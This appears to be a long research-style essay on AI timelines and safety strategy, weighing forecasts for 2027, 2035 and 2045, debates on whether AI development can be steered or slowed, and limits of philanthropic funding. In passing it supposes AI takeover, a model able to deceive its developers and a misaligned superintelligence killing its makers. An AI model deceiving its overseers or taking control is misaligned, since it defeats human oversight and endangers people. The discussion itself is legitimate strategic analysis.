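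MacAskill and Taylor give two reasons why the later AI automates its own research, the more slowly it would improve afterward. First, AI could speed up its own progress by writing better software, designing better chips or building more of them. Software is the quickest to improve and probably the earliest that AI can take over, so an early burst of progress would probably come mainly from software. A later one would depend more on building chips, which takes longer. Second, if each improvement is difficult and expensive, AI will both automate its research later and improve more slowly afterward.

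Slower progress gives institutions more warning. It may also give them longer to use AI systems that are about as capable as people and still under human control. This could remove a limit on how much money safety work can use, because a funder with one AI that can do a job can run as many copies as it can pay for, without recruiting or training anyone.

This argument supports planning for late AI more than it supports delaying AI. A late arrival date is partly evidence that AI is hard to improve, but a law that delayed AI would not make it harder to improve. Companies might also accumulate chips during the delay and then progress faster when it ended. In an interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord accepts that this could happen, although he favours a moratorium on superintelligence. He suggests also restricting the few companies that make essential chip-making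 equipment.

### What more years would cost

The years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous even if AI never takes over. Weaker AI could help someone engineer a pandemic, and rival powers might go to war to stop each other from getting ahead. If superintelligence would provide defences against such threats, each extra year before it arrives adds to the total risk.

People who care about safety may also lose access to the companies that build AI. Many now work at or with the leading labs, which makes those labs more likely to use a new safety method or listen to an unusual concern, such as whether AI systems can have feelings. By 2045, other companies may lead, or a government may run the main project. MacAskill and Taylor expect officials to be harder to reach than lab executives are today, even after allowing for the extra time to build political connections. They expect even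 less influence if the leading project is Chinese.

Their greatest concern about AI coming later is that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would control more of the future. They initially thought the future would probably be better if AI came later. Estimating the effect of Chinese leadership was the main reason they came to doubt this.

### The estimate, factor by factor

To compare the value of a future without a takeover across the three dates, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one, and that a serious failure at any of four points would almost certainly prevent this:

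- Fewer than twenty people could come to control nearly all the world's resources.
- A war, a pandemic or another catastrophe could end humanity or do lasting damage to civilisation.
- Too few of the people with power might have good enough values, meaning values that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection.
- People might fix their values too early or adopt harmful ideas, or groups with different values might fail to reach compromises that benefit both.

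Each probability in the table is the chance of avoiding one of these failures, given no takeover and none of the failures in the rows above.

| Chance of avoiding | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
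| Too few people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failed reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product, recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 she published. With the correct figure, the future is worth 75% more if AI comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2045, down from the published 93%. The ranking of the dates does not change.

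MacAskill's values for 2027 and 2035 are a fifth to a quarter of Taylor's, mostly because he doubts that many people have good enough values. This doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends on ratios. For Taylor, 0.27 divided by 0.21 is 1.29, so if someone could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI comes in 2035, they would need to reduce it by more than 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario to make that the better one to work on. With MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 1.54 points.

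These thresholds are fairly low. If early work reduces takeover risk three times as much as later work, as the crude multiplier in *Timelines to what?* might suggest, focusing on 2027 still achieves about twice as much as focusing on 2035. The thresholds also ignore how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should focus on 2027 even if they could reduce the risk only 65% as much in that scenario by Taylor's figures, or 77% as much by MacAskill's. The November 2026 forecasts therefore weaken the case for focusing on 2035 even if both sets of estimates are right.

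The reasons behind the results are less clear than the totals. Forethought says extreme concentration of power is the main reason the future would be worse if AI comes in 2027. But this factor makes 2035 better than 2027 by only 5% in Taylor's figures and 8% in MacAskill's. Good values add 14% and 22%, and reflection and compromise add 10% and 21%. This may be partly because control by a hundred people isn't extreme enough to count in the table's top row but still makes it less likely that anyone in power has good values.

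Taylor describes her numbers for good values and for reflection as guesses whose basis she can't explain, and MacAskill is especially unsure about reflection. They also have different main reasons for rating 2045 worse than 2035. Taylor expects more failures of reflection, while MacAskill expects fewer people in power to have good values. Their agreement on how to rank the dates is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

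MacAskill and Taylor both warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Taylor's own estimates would do so if, for 2027, she raised the chance of good values from 57% to 65% and the chance of successful reflection from 50% to 58%. The product for 2027 would then be 0.278, just above the 0.275 for 2035. MacAskill and Taylor consider their numbers less important than the principle that people should count the value of survival as well as the chance of it.

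### How much depends on China

MacAskill and Taylor give some reasons why the United States would lose its lead if AI came later, though one reader of the note objected that it hardly explains this and asked whether they assume that America has just been lucky so far. China could learn to make advanced chips itself, and it may be better at expanding industrial production quickly, which would matter more if late AI progress depends on building chips. Ord, who also worries that American export controls will help China's chip industry, adds that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's biggest source of chips. These are good reasons to expect the American lead to shrink, but they don't show that the two countries will be about equally likely to lead by 2045.

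The estimates also depend on what would happen if China won. Taylor puts China's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, at 10% if AI comes in 2027, 30% if it comes in 2035 and 50% if it comes in 2045. Her figures for the United States are 85%, 55% and 35%. If China gains this advantage, she thinks extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely. If the United States does, she puts the risk of a coup at 22% in 2027 and 7% in 2045. MacAskill also uses 50% for China, which neither of them explains, and 10 to 20% for the United States.

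To test how much Taylor's result depends on this, suppose China's chance stays at 10% for all three dates and the United States gains whatever China loses. The chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power then rises to about 88% in 2035 and 90% in 2045. If her other factors stay the same, the future is worth 0.21 if AI comes in 2027, 0.30 in 2035 and 0.19 in 2045. The assumption about China therefore makes 2035 look worse relative to 2027, but 2045 would come last even without it.

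However, Taylor's concern about China also affects her figure for good values in 2045, by an amount she doesn't specify. If that figure stayed at its 2035 level as well, 2045 would be worth 0.22, slightly more than 2027. The critic is right that the assumption matters, but mainly for the comparison between 2027 and 2045. MacAskill also mentions Taylor's argument in the other direction, that once AI can produce extremely persuasive ideas, a state that controls information might protect people from the harmful ones better than an open society could.

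### Who should plan for which date

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on early AI, because this group can plausibly reduce enough additional risk to pass the 29% or 54% threshold. They suggest that funders plan for dates closer to 2035. On a short timeline, safety work will lack skilled people more than money, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028 because new organisations and researchers need time to get started.

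They tentatively recommend that people focus on the possibility that AI arrives in 2045 if their work aims to improve a future without a takeover. They expect a takeover to be less likely if AI comes later, because more people will have worked on the problem and AI will improve more slowly. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 50% in 2027 and 80% in 2045, the same improvement to the future would be worth 60% more in 2045. They don't know whether people could achieve larger or smaller improvements by then, because people would understand the problem better but have less influence over the companies or governments building AI.

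In a reply to Ord, Greenblatt calls this the counterargument he finds most sympathetic, though he still thinks most people should focus on short timelines. To be persuaded, he would have to accept that much of the field's effort should go into improving the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, and that such work achieves more if AI comes late. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain about both. MacAskill's low estimates give some support to the first. If a future without a takeover is worth only 0.068 and the chance of reaching it is 70%, raising its value by 0.01 does about as much good as reducing takeover risk by ten percentage points.

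Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, makes a similar division by type of project. The table combines his examples with those of Forethought.

| Project | Timelines it suits best |
|---|---|
| Policy and governance work inside AI labs | Very short |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Short |
| Investing in today's leading labs | Short |
| US government policy | Almost all |
| Policy work in China and in middle-sized powers | Medium and long |
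| Building an AI safety community in China | Long |
| Supporting candidates for state or junior national office | Medium and long |
| Outreach to school and university students | Medium and long |
| Gaining seniority and growing the AI safety field | Medium and long |

One reader asked Delaney to rate every project under every timeline, so that people who are very unsure about the date could choose projects that do well on all of them. US government policy is the project on his list that comes closest to doing well on all of them. But he notes that Donald Trump's administration may be unusually unwilling to listen to calls for AI safety regulation, which would make political work more promising if AI comes after that administration leaves office.

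Another of Delaney's reasons for focusing on later dates is that many people who work on AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. The right focus also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. An optimist who thinks disaster is likely only if AI comes unusually soon should concentrate on preventing it in that case. A pessimist who thinks humanity has almost no chance unless AI comes late should plan for a late arrival, when success is still possible.

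Delaney refers to a logistic model of success, in which each unit of work multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor. The benefit of a little more work is then proportional to *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of survival. Suppose a pessimist gives humanity a 5% chance of survival if AI comes in 2027 and a 40% chance if it comes in 2045. The product is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in the first case and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the second, so her work does about five times as much good if AI comes later. For an optimist who puts survival at 60% in 2027 and 95% in 2045, the two values are reversed. Two people who agree about timelines and about how safety work helps can therefore still have good reason to prepare for different dates.

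Overall, Delaney finds the arguments for early dates somewhat stronger. He suggests planning for the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived, but he calls this very simplistic and thinks people should specialise. In his view, staff at frontier labs and in important government jobs should prepare for very short timelines, and school students for longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast.

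### Projects that take years

Research for late AI can often wait until it becomes clear that AI is late, but the slow projects that Ord lists cannot. These include founding a research field, building a movement, writing a book and rising through a government department. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members.

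Ord used to think there was no time to write another book about the risks facing humanity, since it would take about five years to have much effect. He later decided he had exaggerated the problem, because with a 20% chance of transformative AI in that time, the book would still keep 80% of its value. In his interview with Wiblin, he concedes that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but argues that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternatives.

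If AI has probability *p* of arriving before a project produces results, the project must be 1/(1 − *p*) times as valuable as a quick alternative to be worth choosing. That multiple is 1.25 at Ord's 20%, 2 at 50%, and 5 at 80%. If quick work also has three times the leverage, the multiples rise to 3.75, 6 and 15. A new research field or a mass movement might still be valuable enough, but a typical book or doctorate might not. Ord guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years should still choose it about half the time after accounting for timelines.

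One critic of Ord argues that he should have narrowed his uncertainty at least as far as Lifland had. The critic also doubts that the date changes the plan much, because preventing a dangerous superintelligence will require influence over reckless companies and politicians whenever it comes. Ord keeps a wide range because well-informed experts disagree, and someone with a narrow range must assume that most of those who disagree are wrong. The disagreement is a good reason not to rule out 2045, but it doesn't mean every date in the range deserves similar weight.

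Other readers pointed out that Ord's examples of transformative AI could occur years apart. AI might leave half of all people permanently unemployable well before it could take over the world. A slow project would then have longer to pay off than the timing of the job losses suggests. Another reader replied that AI able to replace so many workers would probably also make AI research a hundred times faster, so a decade of new ideas would take about five weeks and superhuman AI would soon follow. Ord accepts that his definition is vague, but he uses it because he wants to know when work on AI has to be finished. With a more precise milestone, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, people would still have to guess how it relates to that deadline.

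A longer view also affects how people campaign. Ord recommends that they avoid statements that would discredit the field if AI came late, and that they be less willing to compromise their values to please the people who run today's companies and governments. By 2035 other people may be in charge, and mass unemployment could have made slowing AI popular.

### What delay costs people alive today

MacAskill and Taylor judge each date mainly by its effect on the long-run future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they could live another 1,400 years, if medicine lowered everyone's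 yearly risk of death to that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Launching it immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it would extend lives by only twenty years, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. He often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system and use its help. If he is right, safety work may do the most good during a short period after AGI exists, whenever that is, provided that whoever controls the system is willing to wait.

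The basic model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but only about 0.8% of humanity dies each year, or 170,000 people a day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations entirely, and Bostrom writes in reply to criticism that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent.

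Waiting can be better even if we count only people now alive. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a one-year delay would mean about 62 million avoidable deaths. Ord estimates that a 1% chance of extinction equates to about 80 million expected deaths. A one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it caused.

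## The case that AI development cannot be steered

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that people can neither hold AI back for good nor choose which kind to build, because physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the future of civilisation. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it.

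If AI development cannot be steered, anyone who hopes to stop companies from building AI that replaces human workers is wasting their time, whether that AI arrives in 2027 or 2045. The only choice would be whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

### The argument in six steps

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so nature limits what people can invent and when.
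2. Once a technology becomes possible, someone soon invents it.
3. Societies can hold a technology back if it has good substitutes or pays off slowly, but not if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. AI that replaces workers entirely will offer such advantages, and AI that only assists them cannot compete in the long run.
5. People will therefore automate virtually all work, whatever anyone decides now.
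6. Full automation will do far more good than harm, so it is better to hasten it than to delay it.

The last step needs a separate argument, because something inevitable can still be worth postponing, as death is for most people. Barnett and colleagues expect material abundance and cures that greatly lengthen lives, but they write much less about these benefits than about inevitability.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

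People who call a technology inevitable may mean any of four things:

- *Arrival*: someone will build it sooner or later.
- *Date*: someone will build it at about a certain time.
- *Order*: it will come before or after certain other technologies, such as the means of controlling it.
- *Use*: people will put it to certain purposes, under certain owners and rules.

The stream metaphor supports only the claim that a technology will eventually arrive. Barnett and colleagues go further and predict that people will invent much the same things, in a similar order and by similar means, whatever they decide now. They claim much less about when. They accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and their advice to hasten automation would be pointless if the date could not change.

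In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that it is contradictory to recruit people to bring about something inevitable. He notes that Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to start one. Drago has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, a start-up that wants to build AI models loyal to individual users. His objection fails against someone who thinks that AI is certain to arrive but that its date is not fixed, though that person cannot also claim that nobody influences the pace of AI.

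However, speeding up a technology is easier than delaying it. One well-funded group can speed it up, but a delay requires every group that could build it to slow down. Drago gives the example of the Apollo programme, in which the American government reached the moon long before ordinary economic incentives would have taken anyone there. That example shows only that people can speed up a technology.

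### What repeated invention shows

Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on examples of inventions that two people made independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

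The world would have had the telephone at about the same time without Bell. But Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law and for the same market, so their near tie doesn't show what would have happened if those conditions had been different for both of them.

Suppose ten teams are independently pursuing the same discovery, each would take ten years on average, and each team's chance of success stays constant over time. The first success will then take one year on average. If one team gives up, the average rises to 1.11 years, a delay of about forty days. If a law or a shortage of equipment halves every team's chance of success at any given time, the average rises to two years. Repeated invention is therefore good evidence that one company can't delay AI much by abstaining, but weak evidence about measures that affect every company at once.

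Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out inventions that came late. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reports that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. If serious work on such a valuable drug could take eleven years to begin, even with nobody trying to stop it, economic demand is a weaker force than Barnett and colleagues suggest.

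Their example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. But the supply of computing power depends on how much people choose to spend on chips. Drago adds other choices that sped AI up: Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret, and donors who expected no return pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He believes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but the choices very likely made some difference to the date.

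Barnett and colleagues also compare civilisations that developed separately, and conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farming, cities on a grid, money and tax collectors. The essay also lists the wheel among the inventions shared by separate civilisations. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long but had no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago doubts that explanation because people can push carts themselves.

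Whichever explanation is correct, societies knew about a useful technology for centuries without adopting it. The case is a poor guide to AI, though, because the Aztecs weren't competing with neighbours who had carts, while AI companies and governments watch their rivals closely.

Drago's most serious charge is that nobody could prove the theory wrong. If a technology has not appeared, the theory's defenders can answer that it will appear later or was never important enough. This criticism is fair for claims about what will happen "eventually", but less fair for the claim that societies cannot hold back technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages, since people can judge those advantages before they know whether anyone will adopt the technology.

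### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed down for reasons of safety or ethics. The table compares four of them with AI.

| Technology | What held it back | For how long | Incentives compared with AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Fear of accidents, regulation and high costs | No permits for new reactors from 1978 to 2012 | Coal and gas could do the same job |
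| Genetically modified crops in the European Union | Public opposition and reluctant governments | No new approvals from 1998 to 2004, and very little planting since | Modest savings, and Europe could import food and animal feed |
| Human cloning | Moral objections and national bans | Since the cloning of a sheep in 1996 made it look feasible | No quick economic or military gain |
| Vaccines against strep A bacteria | An American ban on human trials | From the 1970s to the 2000s | Great benefit to patients, but no strategic advantage |

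Caution can hold back even a very valuable technology. Vaccines against strep A were held back while it was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries can also show restraint without a formal agreement. Grace notes that many have avoided cloning people or editing their genes without coordinating explicitly, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

But none of these technologies would have let one country overpower another. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power had substitutes, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better comparison, because they have no substitute and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. This is a strong reply, and I know of no clear counterexample in the table, because every case there lacks the quick, decisive advantage that AI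 may offer.

Even the history of nuclear weapons supports only part of the argument that AI development cannot be steered. More than eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many others could have built them, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Governments failed to prevent the weapons from being developed but had considerable influence over how far they spread and how countries used them.

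The essay's other examples of failed control include strong encryption, which the American government classified as a munition in the 1990s. The restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Training a leading AI model is easier to restrict because it requires huge numbers of chips from a specific supply chain. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, regards this as a significant source of leverage. (He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.) A finished model is harder to control because people can copy the file, much as they copied encryption software.

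Grace's argument raises a more basic problem with the comparison to nuclear weapons. A company may be unable to control a misaligned superintelligence that it builds, whereas a country controls its nuclear weapons. If the superintelligence would probably kill its makers, they have no more reason to build it than to build a useless machine. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. When they claim that AI offers an overwhelming advantage, they assume that its owners will stay in control, or at least believe they will.

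### Whether AI has to replace workers

The essay also claims that AI that replaces people will outcompete AI that helps them. For example, a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Since this applies to almost any job, Barnett and colleagues expect companies that keep human workers to fall behind.

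Drago thinks AI designed to assist people could stay competitive for a long time. Workers who fear losing their jobs would pay for tools that keep them employable, and a large market would help developers improve those tools, much as growing sales made solar panels cheaper. He also favours powerful AI for narrow purposes, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Carlsmith agrees that narrow systems could provide many of AI's benefits, but guesses that relying on them would mean giving up more than their advocates hope.

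Some of Drago's evidence is out of date. He wrote in 2025, when unsupervised agents were still unreliable, but METR's latest chart shows them completing tasks that take a person a week. OpenAI still considers people central to its research, so tools that assist researchers remain valuable, but the advantage he described is shrinking.

His plan also needs time. Renewable energy became competitive after years of subsidies, and he accepts that the long gap between industrialisation and severe climate change gave people a chance to develop it. AI may not leave such a gap. If it replaces many workers before good alternatives exist, those workers will no longer have the money to buy the alternatives. An arrival date of 2027 therefore makes it much harder to steer AI by building a better substitute, even if that approach would have worked by 2045.

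### What a short delay or a different order could change

Grace accepts that AGI will probably be built eventually, and that even huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, but she thinks a delay that short could still be worthwhile. Safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and the public might change its mind quickly, as it did about COVID-19 in February 2020. People could also use a one-year delay to secure another year.

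The earlier illustration, in which making AI safe costs between $100 million and $100 billion, gives a rough idea of how much a year's delay would help. Suppose people spend $1 billion a year from now on. The chance of success is 43% if AI arrives in two years and 49% if it arrives in three. A delay from eight years to nine only raises the chance from 63% to 65%. Under these assumptions, a year's delay raises the chance of success more than three times as much on the short timeline, although people also have less time to arrange it.

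Delay also prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers. Carlsmith supposes that dangers other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year and that safe superintelligence would remove them. On these assumptions, waiting another year improves humanity's chances if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this would be easy for at least a few years, but maybe not for decades. The gains in the illustration are far above that threshold if failing to make AI safe would lead to catastrophe.

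Changing the order of two inventions would sometimes be enough. Suppose a lab will take twelve months to build a model that can deceive its developers and eighteen months to build a reliable test for deception. If it moves some researchers from the model to the test, so that the model takes sixteen months and the test fourteen, the test will be ready first. Drago makes the general point that nobody needs bigger arrows before they can build bigger shields. Changing the order won't work for every defence, because researchers may need to study a dangerous system before they can learn to control it.

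Even if people could not change whether, when or in what order AI technologies arrive, they could still affect how AI is used. *Water Above the Ocean* agrees with Mechanize that technology largely shapes society, but argues that how an inevitable outcome comes about still matters. Britain was bound to lose its empire, for example, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Another critic of Mechanize gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. Nuclear weapons had long since been invented by 1983, but Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war that year by deciding that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

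Ownership of automated companies will matter in a similar way. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett estimated a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within twenty years. Mechanize expects people to live well anyway, from investments, government support or charity. Whether they do will depend on laws and ownership, which the invention doesn't determine.

### Why people worried about AI avoided slowing it down

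For years, many people who feared AI also dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Grace wrote in late 2022 that AI safety researchers around her were willing to try to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, but considered it unrealistic to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She thought they were judging persuasion by a much stricter standard.

She summarises three of their reasons, which she takes from a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. A campaign against AI companies would mostly slow down the United States and the most careful companies, which might let less careful ones, or China, take the lead. Worldwide coordination seemed extremely difficult. A campaign would also betray researchers who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill made labs take safety seriously.

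Grace rejects the charge of betrayal, because many AI researchers are worried too. The median researcher in the surveys she cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%. People outside the safety community could also lead a campaign without damaging anyone's friendships, she argues. She thinks coordination can be much simpler than a global treaty, because public disapproval can discourage people from an activity even if they don't share the concern, and similar laws can spread from one country to another. She guesses that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would slow progress considerably. She has little evidence for this, and her impression that ordinary people are easy to persuade comes largely from conversations with strangers, taxi drivers and her therapist.

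She answers the fear of losing a race more precisely. Her simplest game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building it lowers a player's payoff by 1, and a player who builds it alone takes 10 from the other. Each player does better by building it whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

Grace then adds a chance *p* that building AI destroys everything, which costs both players 10. If the rival holds back, a player who builds can expect 9 − 20*p*, compared with 0 for holding back. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p*, compared with −10 for holding back. The best choice therefore depends on the risk:

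| Chance of disaster | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace works through the case of a 50% risk, where each player should do whatever the other does. The thresholds depend on invented payoffs, and she points out that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, a player whose rival held back should also hold back whenever the risk was above about 8%. Another assumption is that the players agree about the risk. A lab that believes it is 1% will build AI with either payoff, so persuading the lab that the risk is higher may matter as much as promising to hold back.

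### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

The expectation that rivals will build AI can also create the race it predicts. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that to be certain AI will transform society, rather than just think it likely, someone must be sure that machines can be intelligent, that very long historical trends are a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Computer science alone cannot settle these questions. But companies and governments that feel certain have a strong incentive to build AI first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

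Part of their case for doubt has weakened since they wrote it in January 2025. They cite evidence that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, and suggest that AI progress may soon slow. METR has since found the opposite at Anthropic, at least on tasks that are easy to check. Their account of the race is also incomplete, because a company may build a better model only to earn more money, without any belief about AGI.

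The same belief may influence politicians. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses often treated the development of AI as unavoidable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke as if the only open questions were when and how companies would release it. Senator Richard Blumenthal ruled out a pause in AI development as not feasible, though the hearings don't prove that the witnesses changed his mind. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds similar assumptions among people who otherwise disagree, including some critics of AI who consider reform futile.

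Scholars who study technology and society often reject this way of thinking altogether. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that their field has conclusively rejected technological determinism, the idea that technology alone shapes society. That does not directly refute Mechanize, whose main claim is that physics and economics determine which technologies people build. Someone could believe society shapes technology and still think competition leaves companies little choice.

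A company that expects its rivals to race may be right, even if they are racing only because they expect everyone else to. Changing one company's mind would then achieve little unless that company also had reason to believe the others would slow down.

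## The case that philanthropy in particular has come too late

Someone could accept that governments and companies can steer AI but doubt that donors can. On this view, charitable grants might have shaped the technology ten years ago, but corporate budgets are now too large and grants take too long to produce results. The labs and governments that now make the decisions may no longer need donors' help. A donor who believed this would have good reason to support another cause, even if a law or a public campaign could still change the course of AI.

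### Four hundred dollars to one

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that raises money for charitable projects, estimates how much thirteen funders give to AI safety. The estimates total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The estimates are rough, and the totals include some money twice because funders give to one another.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to make $720 to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The total is about 400 times what donors give to AI safety in a year. Fitzgerald expects the four companies' spending to reach roughly a trillion dollars in 2027.

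Correcting this total for what it includes and leaves out would not come close to closing the gap. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion on its cloud business, which also provides ordinary computing. But the total leaves out other large builders of data centres. SpaceX alone plans to invest $88 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

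Donors could once pay for a leading AI lab. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and received about $137 million in donations over its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). OpenAI later spent more than $100 million to train a single model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab with a yearly budget of under $3 million, has stopped trying to build the largest open models and now studies how AI systems make decisions.

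"You can't play on the capital expenditure turf," Mike Kubzansky, who runs Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. But he thinks donors can still pay for AI's equivalent of seat belts, such as systems for auditing models. His organisation has also supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, is offering a prize of $5 to $20 million for starting supervised inspections between frontier labs. The four companies spend $20 million in a quarter of an hour. Nobody yet knows whether the prize will persuade any lab to take part.

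The ratio of 400 to 1 doesn't directly determine how much a donation can achieve, because money spent on a data centre doesn't cancel out money spent on an audit. Similarly, a law requiring inspections costs about as much to draft whether the companies spend $7 billion or $700 billion. If the chance of a good outcome instead equalled safety's share of all the money spent, doubling corporate spending would roughly halve the value of each donated dollar.

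Passing the law is harder, because companies can respond to a campaign by lobbying more, and they can easily outspend any charity. This is a serious objection to relying on cheap political influence. But extra lobbying probably has diminishing returns too, and voters who distrust technology companies may discount the companies' arguments.

Corporate money also makes researchers more expensive for donors to fund. Companies such as OpenAI and Google have hired away EleutherAI's staff at three or four times their previous pay. If a charity has to triple salaries to match, the same grant pays for only a third as many researchers.

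Other donors' money may be a better reason for pessimism than the companies' money. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar is worth less the more people will have spent on safety, and donors' yearly spending has more than tripled since 2025. Three years of giving, through the end of 2028, would total $1.7 billion at the 2025 rate and $5.6 billion at the 2026 rate. Counting only that money, the next dollar is worth less than a third as much at the higher rate. Doubling the probability of early AI would raise its value to only about 60% of what it was at the lower rate. The fall would be smaller if the count included earlier donations and the labs' own safety budgets. It also results from donors taking the problem seriously, so it is hardly evidence that they have come too late.

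Much more money may follow. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that philanthropists could have about $370 billion in assets and spend $37 to $100 billion a year. Even all of this annual spending would equal only 5 to 14% of the four companies' current capital spending, and it would be shared among many causes.

### How long a grant takes

A grant takes time to affect AI. The grantee usually has to hire people, who then do research or earn the trust of officials, and a lab or government has to adopt the result. Suppose AI arrives in 24 months and a project needs five months for the funder's decision, four for hiring, twelve for research and six for adoption. The project will finish three months too late. If the funder decides in two weeks instead, the project will finish six weeks before AI arrives.

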